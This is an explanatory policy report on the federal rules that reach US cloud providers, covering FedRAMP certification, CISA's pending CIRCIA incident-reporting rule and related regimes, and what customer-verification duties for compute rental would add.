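# Federal rules that already govern US cloud providers, and what customer verification would add

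## What are cloud providers, and how does federal law reach them?

A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing, storage or software over a network, from data centers it runs or leases. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and IBM are among the best-known American providers. Their customers include hobbyists, hospitals, banks, AI developers and federal departments, who pay for what they use instead of buying and housing their own machines. No federal agency is responsible for regulating the cloud industry as a whole, but several regulate parts of what cloud companies do, mostly under laws Congress wrote for other purposes.

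The usual description of cloud computing comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory inside the Commerce Department. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) lists five characteristics. Customers order capacity themselves, without dealing with a person at the provider, and reach it over ordinary networks. Many customers share one pool of machines, capacity grows and shrinks quickly, and the provider meters use. Self-service and metering matter for the law because a provider can take on a customer no employee has ever spoken to, yet still have a running record of how much each account consumes.

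### Service models and resellers

Mell and Grance sort cloud services by how much the customer controls. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing, storage and networking, and installs whatever software it likes, including the operating system. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also supplies the operating system and programming tools, and the customer brings its own application. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses the provider's finished application, such as email in a web browser. A laboratory that trains an AI model on rented chips is normally an IaaS customer, since it needs to run its own code. Someone who types questions into a chatbot is using SaaS.

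Many companies fit more than one category. A large provider commonly sells all three kinds of service. A small software company often rents its infrastructure from a large provider, so it is both a cloud provider to its own users and a cloud customer itself. In a February 2023 study, *The Financial Services Sector's Adoption of Cloud Services*, the U.S. Department of the Treasury noted that a bank may depend on a big cloud company indirectly, through a vendor that runs on that company's services.

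Resellers buy capacity from a cloud provider and sell it under their own contracts, often with billing and technical support included. The provider's contract is then with the reseller, and the provider may know little about the end customer. This matters a great deal for a rule about knowing one's customers, but hardly at all for a rule about data center security, because the machines are the same whoever pays for them.

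### Who secures what

Cloud providers and their customers divide the security work, an arrangement the industry calls shared responsibility. The National Security Agency (NSA) describes the usual split in *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024). Under every service model, the customer is typically responsible for its own data, devices and accounts, and decides who has access. Under IaaS, the customer also secures the operating system and applications and sets the network rules, while the provider secures the physical equipment and keeps customers isolated from one another. Under PaaS, the provider takes over the operating system and platform software, and the customer is responsible for its own code and settings. Under SaaS, the provider also secures the application, leaving the customer responsible mainly for its data, settings and list of users.

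According to the NSA, customers tend to assume that their cloud provider protects more than it does, and providers are not responsible for noticing when an intruder exploits a customer's mistake. The U.S. Department of the Treasury found that many security incidents happen because users misconfigure cloud services.

The split complicates any law that requires a company to secure "its" systems or report "its" incidents. If a hospital leaves a rented storage folder open to the public and a thief copies the patient records, the failure is the hospital's, because the provider's equipment worked as designed. But if an attacker breaks the isolation between customers on a shared machine, the provider has failed, and the breach may become an incident for every customer on the machine, each with its own regulators to notify.

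The same arrangement limits what a provider sees. Cloud platforms carry out customers' commands automatically, without anyone at the provider reviewing them, and many providers promise to look inside a customer's account only in particular circumstances, as the NSA explains. So a provider usually knows how much computing an account uses and who pays the bill, but may not know what the computing is for.

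### Five routes into federal law

No single federal statute governs cloud providers. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) calls federal cybersecurity rulemaking in general a "fragmented architecture", and the phrase fits cloud regulation well. A provider comes under federal duties if it sells to the government, counts as critical infrastructure, has listed shares, deals with consumers, or supplies banks.

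Providers that sell to the government face the most detailed requirements. A cloud service that holds federal agencies' data generally needs a FedRAMP certification, the government-wide security approval that officials called an "authorization" until 2026. Individual agencies also add their own contract clauses. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, reported in October that security and breach-reporting rules were close to completion for contractors that handle "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but unclassified government material. A company can avoid all these requirements by not selling to the government, but that is hardly realistic for the largest providers.

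Critical infrastructure means systems so vital that their loss would debilitate national security, the economy or public health. Federal policy recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology. The main duty tied to this designation, reporting serious cyber incidents, has not yet taken effect. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, to require companies to make these reports. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, found on November 10 that the final rule was still under White House review and that only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA.

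The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to tell investors about serious cyber incidents and about how they manage cyber risk. The duty applies to listed companies in every industry, but not to privately held cloud providers. Where the cloud business is one division of a larger group, as at Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the duty falls on the listed parent.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, including those of cloud providers that deal with consumers. It has long treated poor data security, and broken promises about it, as such practices.

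The last group of regulators reaches cloud providers through banks. The ABA Banking Journal (2023) cites the Bank Service Company Act as a source of the federal banking agencies' authority to examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank. Much of the pressure on providers is indirect, because banks remain responsible for the risks of the services they choose and so press their providers for information and audit rights. Early adopters told the U.S. Department of the Treasury that audit rights were particularly hard to negotiate. Treasury, which coordinates security policy for the financial sector, imposed no new requirements in its study.

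| Regime | Legal source | Whom it covers | What it requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022 | Cloud services that federal agencies use | A security certification, and continuing evidence that the service still merits it | The FedRAMP office at the General Services Administration, and the agencies that buy |
| Agency contract clauses | Federal acquisition regulations and individual contracts | Contractors, according to the clauses they sign | Depending on the clause: security plans, audits, breach reports | The contracting agency |
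| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | The 2022 act and CISA's proposed rule of 2024 | As proposed: organizations in the 16 sectors above small-business size, and some smaller ones | Reports of substantial cyber incidents and of ransom payments | CISA, by subpoena and by referral to the Attorney General |
| SEC disclosure | Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and a 2023 rule | Companies that file public reports under the act | Disclosure of material cyber incidents and of how the company manages cyber risk | SEC |
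| FTC data security | Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act | Most businesses, with exceptions such as banks | No unfair or deceptive practices, including in data security | FTC, mainly case by case |
| Bank service supervision | Bank Service Company Act and the banking agencies' incident rules | Companies that perform certain services for banks | Openness to examination, and notice to affected banks after serious incidents | Federal Reserve, Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, Office of the Comptroller of the Currency |

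A very large provider can be subject to federal law through all five routes at once, in which case every row of the table applies to it. A young private company that rents AI chips to other startups, with no government or bank customers, may be subject only to the FTC today, and later also to CISA if the final rule covers companies of its size or type. How much federal regulation a provider faces therefore depends on whom it sells to and how it raised its money, and only loosely on how much computing power it controls.

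### Duties about the provider and duties about its customers

Every row of the table concerns the provider's own conduct and the security of its service. Officials want to know whether the controls work, whether someone broke in, whether investors were told, and whether the company kept its promises. Customers appear in these regimes only as people to protect. The FTC, for instance, wants to prevent the theft of their data.

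A duty about customers instead treats the customer as a possible source of harm. The provider has to find out something about the people it serves, and may have to refuse or report them. US law already contains some duties of this kind. Sanctions law, for example, forbids American companies, including cloud providers, from doing business with people and organizations on government lists. But checking a name against a list is a much smaller task than establishing that the name is real and finding out who is using it. A provider could hold a FedRAMP certification, meet SEC disclosure rules and satisfy bank examiners without knowing who is renting its machines.

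Customer verification would fill that gap. It would require a provider to establish who a customer is, and who owns or controls it, before or while serving it. Bankers call this practice "know your customer", or KYC. The Commerce Department proposed a version for IaaS providers in 2024. Verification is relevant to AI policy because training the most capable models requires very large numbers of advanced chips, which many developers rent. The United States restricts exports of such chips to China and some other countries, but a customer abroad can use them over the network while the hardware stays in an American data center. Supporters also see cloud providers as a practical place to learn who is training powerful models. A few companies hold most of the market, and they can easily spot an order for thousands of chips in their usage data. However, the name on the order may not identify the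 actual user, because providers allow self-service sign-up and some customers buy through resellers.

### Fragmentation, overlap, duplication and conflict

Complaints about federal cyber rules tend to treat several different problems as one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, distinguishes three of them in *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015). GAO wrote its definitions for programs that deliver services, such as food assistance, so applying them to regulation means replacing the beneficiary of a service with the company that has to comply.

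GAO defines fragmentation as more than one agency being involved in the same broad area of national need, with opportunities to improve how government serves it. The first part can be checked by counting agencies. The second is a judgment, and it is better left out of the definition because it makes fragmentation bad by definition. GAO itself grants that involving several agencies can be appropriate or even beneficial because of the size or complexity of the task. In banking, fragmentation causes a problem even though nobody has to file anything twice. Each financial regulator looks at the institutions under its own legal authority, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury concluded that, as a result, no single agency can see the full extent of the sector's dependence on cloud services.

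Agencies overlap when they have similar goals, carry out similar activities or aim at similar beneficiaries. Once CIRCIA reporting begins, a publicly traded cloud company may have to report a serious break-in to both CISA and the SEC. Much of the staff work for the two reports will be the same. But CISA wants technical detail that can help other organizations defend themselves, while the SEC wants investors to learn what the incident means for the business, so neither report can simply replace the other.

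Duplication is narrower. It occurs when two or more agencies provide the same services to the same people or, in the case of regulation, impose the same requirements on them. GAO's 2026 review, *Cybersecurity Regulations*, gives the example of a contractor that must document its security plans for several federal departments, including State and Transportation, and may end up sending each one similar information. GAO places fragmentation, overlap, and duplication on a continuum and treats the first two as possible early signs of the third.

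Conflict is separate from those three. Two requirements conflict when a company cannot easily meet both because their definitions, deadlines or demands differ. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) cites an earlier case in which four federal agencies gave state governments different limits on how many failed log-on attempts to allow before locking a user out. If each number is a maximum, a state can satisfy all four agencies by adopting the lowest, so this conflict is mild, though it causes expense and inconvenience. A conflict is more serious when obeying one rule means breaking another, and the two kinds should be kept distinct.

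Harmonization is the usual proposed solution. GAO's 2026 review defines it as the development and adoption of consistent standards and regulations. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes it from reciprocity, where one agency accepts a compliance assessment made for another. Harmonization would solve the log-on problem, since the four agencies need only agree on a number. A contractor that must satisfy several departments needs reciprocity, because under harmonization alone it would still have to send its security plan to each of them, though on matching forms.

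## What must a cloud provider do to sell to federal agencies?

A cloud provider usually needs two approvals before a federal agency can put its data on the provider's service. The first comes from FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which certifies that the service has gone through a standard security assessment. The second comes from the agency, which decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The agency's contract may add duties that neither approval covers.

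### The law and policy behind FedRAMP

FedRAMP began in 2011 as White House policy, and Congress put it into law with the FedRAMP Authorization Act of December 23, 2022. The Act, as published by FedRAMP, places the program in the General Services Administration (GSA) and limits it to cloud services that process unclassified information that agencies use. Under the U.S. Code, a FedRAMP Board sets the security requirements, which must be consistent with NIST's standards.

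Agencies' current instructions come from *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), a memorandum that officials usually cite as M-24-15. Shalanda Young issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and manage technology. According to FedRAMP's *Timeline*, the memorandum replaced the earlier policy entirely and was meant to increase the number of approved services quickly, partly through automation.

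The Act's final clauses repeal it on December 23, 2027, five years after enactment. MeriTalk reported in July 2026 that Congress was preparing to reauthorize the program. If Congress did not reauthorize it by then, FedRAMP could presumably continue as executive policy, as it did before 2022, but agencies would no longer have a statutory duty to reuse one another's security assessments.

### From application to certification

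In June 2026 FedRAMP replaced most of its scattered guidance with a single set of requirements, the Consolidated Rules for 2026. Under its certification rules (FedRAMP, 2026), a provider first lists its service in the FedRAMP Marketplace, a public catalog, and chooses a class of certification. It then assembles a package containing an overview of the service, a record of its security decisions, and a real or sample copy of the report it will send regularly once certified. Much of the package must be in JSON, a structured text format that software can read, instead of the Word and Excel templates that providers used to fill in.

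For any class above the lowest, an assessor that FedRAMP recognizes must have examined the service within the previous three months. The provider must also have checked the package within the previous seven days. Consultants and assessors may help, but the provider must submit the application, because FedRAMP found that third-party applications caused confusion about who was responsible for the contents. If the package meets the requirements, FedRAMP certifies the service.

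FedRAMP has replaced the Low, Moderate and High impact levels with four certification classes. The table's last column applies only to 20x, the newer of FedRAMP's two certification routes.

| Class | Closest old category | Main evidence | Automated checks for each security indicator (20x only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "FedRAMP Ready" listing | A recent outside audit, plus a short list of FedRAMP rules | Optional |
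| B | Low | Independent assessment | At least 1, recommended |
| C | Moderate | Independent assessment; under 20x, also six months of results | At least 2 |
| D | High | Independent assessment; under 20x, also 18 months of results | At least 4 |

Class A is for newcomers. A provider can qualify with a SOC 2 Type II report, a private-sector audit of how well a company's controls worked over a period of time. Once the service has a federal customer, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher (FedRAMP, July 2026).

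FedRAMP tells buyers that a class letter reflects the depth of information in the package, not the security of the product. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* describes the classes as levels of security. Many buyers will probably read them the same way, since the higher classes require more checks and faster incident reports.

From July 4, 2026, new 20x applicants had to adopt the new rules, and other providers could choose to. The rules become mandatory for all providers on January 1, 2027, though some parts have their own dates and grace periods. Under FedRAMP's schedule for 20x, for example, the requirements on finding and fixing vulnerabilities apply from December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027.

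### How FedRAMP 20x differs from Rev5

The older route, Rev5, takes its name from the fifth revision of NIST's catalog of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. A provider documents how it handles each control on a long list, from account management to log retention. Most applicants also need a sponsor, an agency that has already completed its own authorization of the service and sent FedRAMP a signed letter. This is hard for newcomers, which have to find an agency willing to do that work for an uncertified product. In a preview of the 2026 rules, FedRAMP acknowledged that providers typically had to build a separate government version of their product, a "gov cloud", with its own infrastructure and compliance staff.

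GSA announced FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. It requires no sponsor and replaces much of the written description with Key Security Indicators, which are outcomes a provider must demonstrate, such as restricting network traffic or logging changes. For example, where a Rev5 applicant might explain its firewall policy in a paragraph for an assessor to review, a 20x applicant would have software repeatedly test the live settings and record whether they pass. Agencies can then see how the service has performed over months as well as on the day of the assessment.

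FedRAMP tested the idea in two pilots. The first, at the Low level, drew 26 submissions and produced 12 approvals by September 2025. The second, at the Moderate level, drew 14 submissions and produced eight approvals by March 2026. More approvals followed in both pilots, so these figures understate the final pass rates. The second pilot admitted only companies that had passed the first, AI services on a priority list, and certain tools that other providers need for compliance (FedRAMP, 2026).

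A more worrying finding in the same account of the second pilot is that assessors were unsure how deeply to test. An agency that relies on someone else's assessment needs to know that a different assessor would have tested about as deeply.

Slow approvals were the main reason for the overhaul. FedRAMP (2025) described itself as "operating in crisis" at the start of fiscal year 2025. Approvals were taking more than a year, sometimes nearly two, and just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. The program then completed a record 144 authorizations that fiscal year. But 20x had received only 26 submissions by then, so most of the improvement must have come from clearing the backlog on the older route.

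It is too early to judge 20x at scale. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported on November 3 that the AI search company Perplexity had just received the first full Class C certification. Seven services held Class A, and nearly 100 products had begun the process. Another 12 services held pilot certifications at Class B, and about 14, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, held them at Class C. No service had a full 20x certification at Class B or D yet.

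FedRAMP will nevertheless stop taking new Rev5 applications after June 11, 2027, although existing certifications will remain active until at least December 31, 2028, according to its *What's Changing in 2026*. The timing could be awkward for large infrastructure providers, because FedRAMP's preview recommended Rev5 for services that run their own data centers and for those seeking Class D. As of July, FedRAMP planned to pilot 20x at Class D in late 2026 and open it formally in early 2027. The draft pilot requirements that FedRAMP (2026) listed in October are for "cloud-hosted" services, so the route for companies that own the underlying data centers is less settled.

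### How far one certification goes

FedRAMP is supposed to spare providers from repeating the same assessment for every agency. The U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* requires this form of reciprocity for FedRAMP. An agency must presume that the assessment in a FedRAMP package is adequate for its own decision about the service. It must also check whether a certification already exists before starting work on a new one, and reuse existing material as far as practicable.

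Suppose the Department of Agriculture wants to use a certified email service. Its staff read the package, consider what information the department will put on the service, configure the settings the customer is responsible for, and ask a senior official to sign an "authorization to operate". The department should not repeat the security tests. Another department would use the same package but make its own decision.

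The presumption applies only to the evidence. The agency still makes the decision and remains legally responsible for its own information security. FedRAMP concluded that its old term, "FedRAMP authorization", obscured this distinction and that far too many people took the approval as an acceptance of risk on behalf of the whole government, so it now uses "certification".

The section of M-24-15 that FedRAMP reproduces further limits the presumption. It applies only to uses at or below the level of the certification, and only while the provider keeps the certification up to date. An agency can also set the presumption aside if it has a "demonstrable need" for more security, for instance because a particular law governs its use of the service, or if the package is so deficient that the agency cannot base a decision on it. In the second case, the agency must record its reasons.

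The 2026 rules make it harder for agencies to add demands informally. FedRAMP (2026) prohibits agencies from requiring extra security material from a certified service unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. Agencies also need such a finding before they can require 20x instead of Rev5, or Rev5 instead of 20x.

None of this obliges an agency to use a certified service. Representative James Walkinshaw of Virginia told a FedRAMP conference in July 2026 that progress could stall after certification if agencies were short of staff, unfamiliar with the new process or unenthusiastic about it. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether he is right, because FedRAMP conceded in November that it lacked the data to show how widely agencies use the pilot services, and it had stopped publishing its figures on reuse in July.

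### What a certified provider must keep doing

A provider can lose its certification if it neglects its continuing duties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, the quarterly report includes planned changes, vulnerabilities the provider has decided to accept, and any reported incidents. If there were no incidents, the provider must attest to that. The report also names every agency that uses the service directly.

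The notice a provider must give when it changes its service depends on the risk. Routine, recurring changes require none. For other changes that introduce no substantial new risk, the provider must notify FedRAMP and its agency customers within 10 business days after finishing. For a "transformative" change, which does introduce substantial new risk, it must notify them 30 business days before work starts, again 10 business days before, and give further notices afterwards.

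Providers must also maintain an inbox for urgent security messages, and FedRAMP tests it. FedRAMP (2026) says it created this rule after its messages about a CISA emergency directive failed to reach providers because their inboxes and ticketing systems were poorly maintained.

### Incident reports under the 2026 rules

FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* requires providers to report incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customers' data. Under this rule, a provider doesn't have to report a break-in that affects only commercial customers' data and is unlikely to spread. Under a separate procedure, providers post outages on a status page that FedRAMP and agency customers can see.

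To report an incident, the provider emails FedRAMP, notifies each affected agency through that agency's own procedure, and posts an update on the portal where it shares security documents. If an incident affects 20 agencies, the provider may therefore have to follow 20 procedures under one program. FedRAMP's *Incident Communications Procedures* (2026), a draft from May, also named CISA as a recipient, but the final rule describes the duty as owed to FedRAMP and government customers.

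Deadlines depend on the service's class and on the incident's severity, rated from 1 to 5. An incident with a minimal effect on agencies is a 1, one that disrupts a single agency's work is a 3, and one that debilitates more than one agency is a 5. A provider that does not promptly estimate the rating must treat the incident as a 5.

| Class | First report, ratings 3 to 5 | First report, ratings 1 and 2 | Updates | Final report, after recovery |
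|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 hours (recommended) | 1 business day (recommended) | Every business day (recommended) | 3 business days |
| B | 6 hours | 1 business day | Every business day | 3 business days |
| C | 1 hour | 24 hours for a 2, 1 business day for a 1 | Every 6 hours to every business day | 6 hours to 1 business day |
| D | 15 minutes | 1 hour | Every 3 to 24 hours | 3 to 24 hours |

Under the previous rule, providers had one hour to report any suspected or confirmed incident of any severity, as Crowell & Moring's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures* notes. The new deadlines are looser for most services and much tighter for serious incidents at Class D. Providers have more time than the fifteen-minute deadline suggests, because the clock starts only after they have determined that the incident is reportable. The rule requires a "prompt"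 determination but sets no deadline for it. The first report needs to contain only what the provider knows at that point.

When a provider lacks proper reporting procedures, FedRAMP asks for a corrective plan and allows three months to carry it out. At worst, the provider loses its certification and, with it, its federal customers.

### Contract duties that FedRAMP does not absorb

A company that sells cloud services to the Defense Department must meet the department's own cloud security standards, which build on FedRAMP's, and report cyber incidents to the department. A separate contract clause gives defense contractors 72 hours to report cyber incidents that affect sensitive defense information. If they store that information with an outside cloud provider, the provider has to meet a standard equivalent to FedRAMP's Moderate level. A cloud company that has never sold anything to the government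 can therefore come under pressure to meet federal standards because its customers are defense contractors.

The department checks contractors' security through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it began to phase into contracts in November 2025. The second of CMMC's three levels tests a contractor against NIST Special Publication 800-171, requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information on contractors' own systems. FedRAMP assesses a cloud service that agencies will use, so a cloud company that is also a defense contractor may need both. FedRAMP considered letting a CMMC Level 2 assessment count toward its entry class, according to Mondaq's legal alert *FedRAMP issues final proposed changes to cloud authorization process*. The final list of accepted assessments does not include CMMC.

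For most civilian agencies, the pending rule on controlled unclassified information would fill a similar role. Starks reported that the June 2026 draft requires contractors to follow SP 800-171 and to report unauthorized access to this information within 72 hours of discovery. An earlier draft allowed eight hours and also covered suspected incidents. The government chose 72 hours partly to match CISA's planned rule, but the Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 days. Lawyers who follow the rule thought it could be issued by the end of 2026, and probably no later than the end of President Trump's term.

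The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that, even with the longer deadline, contractors would still have to notify each agency's own contact point instead of one central office. If the rule takes effect as drafted, a provider with a Class C service could owe a FedRAMP report within an hour and a contract report within 72 hours for the same break-in. Contractors also complain that agencies do not always mark controlled information clearly, so a company may not know that it owes the contract report. Mistakes could be expensive, because the government increasingly uses the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding it, to penalize contractors for poor cybersecurity.

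### Does FedRAMP ask about a provider's other customers?

When a company chooses to sell to the government, FedRAMP certifies particular services, not the whole company. A provider could get a government version of its cloud certified while renting AI chips to commercial customers through a service that FedRAMP has never assessed.

The rules on applications, quarterly reports and incidents do not require a provider to identify its commercial customers, even for a certified service. The customer list in the quarterly report covers federal agencies. Access controls protect the service from its users by governing who can log in and what each account can do, but a provider can apply them without finding out who owns the company that pays the bill. The declarations of foreign interests that the Authorization Act provides for come from the independent assessors and cover the assessors' own foreign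 ties.

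## What would cloud providers have to report to CISA after a cyber incident?

FedRAMP's reporting rules cover incidents that affect federal customers' data. CIRCIA would also cover the rest of a provider's business. A provider would have 72 hours to tell CISA about a serious break-in, even to a service that only commercial customers use, and 24 hours to report any ransom it paid. Neither duty applies yet. Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022 but left CISA to define in a final rule which companies and incidents the act covers and when the duties begin.

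### Where the rule stands

CISA published its proposal on April 4, 2024. The act gave the agency 18 months, until October 2025, to issue a final rule. In August 2025, a federal regulatory agenda moved the date to May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). CISA then scheduled online town hall meetings for March and early April 2026 to hear more from industry, but they were delayed until June. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security.

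CISA also missed the September target, and sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026. It was still under review on November 10, Mascellino reported. A review can take up to 90 days, so this one could last until the end of December. But *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October post by the law firm Wiley, noted that many final rules have cleared White House review in a few weeks.

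The draft final rule is not public, so the 2024 proposal is the best available guide to what CISA will require, except where the act itself sets the requirement, as it does for the two deadlines.

### Which cloud providers would have to report

CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) would apply to an organization in a critical infrastructure sector if it meets either of two tests. The first is whether it exceeds the Small Business Administration's size limit for its industry, which the biggest cloud providers do many times over.

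The second test depends on what the organization does, however small it is. Several of its criteria could apply to a cloud provider:

- It knowingly provides information technology services to the federal government, as any provider with a federal customer does.
- It is a defense contractor that must already report cyber incidents to the Defense Department.
- It is an internet service provider as well as a cloud provider.
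- It developed, and still sells, licenses or maintains, software with certain sensitive functions, such as managing privileges or directly controlling computing resources.

The software criterion could cover small providers that have never dealt with the government. Programs that divide one physical machine among many customers need privileged access to the hardware. A startup that wrote and maintains such a program for its own cloud would arguably have to report, while a competitor of the same size that installed someone else's program might not.

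CISA estimated that the rule would apply to 316,244 organizations, and that they would file 210,525 reports by 2033, or about two for every three organizations. It estimated the cost to industry at $1.4 billion, or roughly $4,400 per organization. The largest part of that is for reading and understanding the rule, followed by keeping records and then reporting. Attackers constantly target large cloud providers, which would probably file and spend far more than these averages.

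### What makes an incident "substantial"

An organization would have to report a cyber incident that leads to any one of four results:

1. A substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in its systems. In other words, someone sees, alters or blocks access to what they should not.
2. A serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations.
3. A disruption of its ability to do business or to deliver goods or services.
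4. Unauthorized access to its systems or nonpublic information through a compromised cloud provider, another company that hosts its data or manages its systems, or its supply chain.

The harm must actually have happened. CISA would not normally expect reports of blocked phishing emails, failed login attempts, or stolen passwords that the company cancelled before anyone used them. It would not usually count a few minutes of downtime on a public website either, unless the website is a core part of what the company sells, as it is for webmail providers. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a cloud provider's control panel.

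Applying the definition takes a lot of judgment because it contains no threshold in hours, dollars or records. "Disruption" in the third result has no qualifier, although CISA said it would interpret the word as implying some degree of significance. CISA based parts of the wording on an interagency council's model definition, which may help if other agencies adopt the same model.

The fourth result has no qualifier either, and CISA intends the threshold to be low. A hospital or utility would have to report even a minor intrusion if it came through a compromised cloud provider. CISA says one such compromise can reach thousands of organizations, so it needs to see how far the attack has spread even when most victims suffered little. It cites the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in legitimate software updates, as one of the main reasons Congress passed the act.

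The definition excludes some events, so a company need not report security testing that it asked for, a lawful government search, or a threat to disrupt its systems that no one has carried out.

### When provider and customer each owe a report

The duty to report falls on the organization that suffers the harm. A cloud provider would have to report only if it falls under the rule and itself experiences one of the four results. An attacker reaching customers through the provider's service would not be enough on its own. But CISA adds that a provider could experience the third result indirectly, if so many customers were in trouble that its own business was substantially disrupted.

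Suppose a hospital with 150 beds keeps its patient records with a large cloud provider. On Monday morning the provider's engineers conclude that an intruder has broken the isolation between customers and has had access for weeks. CISA would typically treat lasting access as a substantial loss of confidentiality, so the provider must report by Thursday morning. On Wednesday morning the provider works out which customers the intruder reached and calls the hospital. The rule covers the hospital because it has at least 100 beds. The hospital must report by Saturday morning, even if the intruder opened only a few of its records, because the access came through a compromised cloud provider. A small dental practice on the same machine would probably not have to report to CISA.

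If the hospital had instead left a storage folder open to the public by mistake, the provider would not have to report it, and the hospital would have to only if its loss was substantial.

The proposed rule does not require the provider to notify the hospital. The hospital's 72 hours start when it reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so a provider that does not notify the hospital delays the report to CISA but does not put the hospital in breach. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) advises companies to require prompt notification in their supplier contracts. The hospital could also authorize the provider to file on its behalf, but would remain responsible for the report. In its own report, the provider could not disclose customers' communications and files that the Stored Communications Act protects.

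Providers would not have to tell CISA about customers who misuse their services. If a criminal rents servers under a false name and uses them to break into a bank, the provider would not have to report it, because its own systems worked normally. The bank would have to report the break-in and include what it knows about the attacker, such as the network addresses involved. Those addresses might lead investigators to the rented servers, but the proposed rule would not require the provider to know who rented them.

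### Deadlines, contents and records

| Report | What prompts it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | A reasonable belief that a substantial incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| Ransom report | A ransom payment after a ransomware attack, even if the attack was not substantial | 24 hours after payment |
| Joint report | A substantial incident in which the company also pays a ransom within the first 72 hours | 72 hours after the reasonable belief |
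| Supplemental report | Substantial new or different information, or a ransom payment after the first report | Promptly, or 24 hours after a payment |

A company does not need to know what caused an incident before it reports. The reporting deadline starts once the company reasonably believes that someone without lawful authority may be responsible, if the effects are serious enough. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* sets that deadline at 72 hours, and CISA cannot shorten or extend it.

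Under the proposal, an incident report would describe the affected systems and their locations, the dates, the effect on operations, the weaknesses the attackers exploited, and the defenses in place at the time. It would also cover the attackers' methods and any clues to their identity, and include a sample of the malicious software if the company has one. A ransom report would add the amount, the currency, the payment instructions, and whether paying worked. Companies would have to supply only what is available and applicable. They would also have to update CISA until they notify it that the incident is over and fully resolved.

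Companies would file through a form on CISA's website. On November 9, 2026, CISA released a more detailed form for the reports it already receives. The form covers whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and describes the attackers' behavior in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used framework. Mascellino noted that CISA did not say whether it would use the form under CIRCIA.

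A company would also have to keep its evidence for at least two years after its last required report, including correspondence with the attackers, system logs, copies of malicious software, forensic images of computers, and any consultant's report on the incident. Under the proposal, it would not have to create records it doesn't already have. Cloud systems generate so many logs that a provider could find it harder to decide which ones are relevant than to write the report.

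### Enforcement and legal protection

If CISA has reason to believe that a company failed to report, perhaps because of a news story, it would first send the company a request for information. The company cannot appeal the request. If it doesn't answer, or answers inadequately, CISA's director may issue a subpoena, though no sooner than 72 hours after the request. The company then has seven days to appeal to the same director. If it still refuses, the director can ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

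CISA proposed no fine for failing to report an incident. A company that sells to the government could, however, be barred from federal contracts, because CISA's director must refer cases that may justify suspension or debarment. Knowingly making false statements to CISA can also bring criminal penalties. The U.S. Code requires CISA to publish yearly counts of its requests, subpoenas and referrals to the Attorney General, so outsiders can see how often it uses these powers.

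Companies that report get legal protections. The U.S. Code exempts their reports from freedom-of-information laws, which otherwise let the public request government records. Under the proposed rule, filing a report does not waive any legal privilege, and no one can sue a company for filing or use the report as evidence in court. Regulators may not bring an enforcement case based on information they obtained solely from a report, unless they accept a CISA filing as meeting their own reporting requirements.

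The word "solely" means that CIRCIA does not stop the FTC from investigating a reported break-in if it also learns of it from a newspaper or a customer. The ban on using reports as evidence also covers drafts and other documents a company created only for the report, but not logs or forensic findings that would have existed anyway.

The protections also cover answers to CISA's first request for information, but they end once CISA issues a subpoena. CISA may then pass what it receives to prosecutors or regulators, who can use it against the company. A company that missed its deadline therefore has a good reason to answer the first request.

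### The exception for reports to other agencies

In 2024, CISA counted more than three dozen federal requirements to report cyber incidents already in effect. Congress expected some companies to have to report the same incident twice, so the act excuses a company from reporting to CISA if a law, regulation or contract requires it to give another federal agency "substantially similar" information within a substantially similar time. This exception applies only if CISA and the other agency have an agreement and a way to share the reports.

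CISA proposes to interpret these conditions strictly. It would generally compare the two agencies' forms field by field to check whether the fields are functionally equivalent. An agreement would count only once CISA had posted it on its website, and CISA could end it at any time. Each company would have to confirm that the agreement covers its situation. A covered company would still have to keep the same records for two years, and it would have to file updates with CISA unless the agreement covers updates too.

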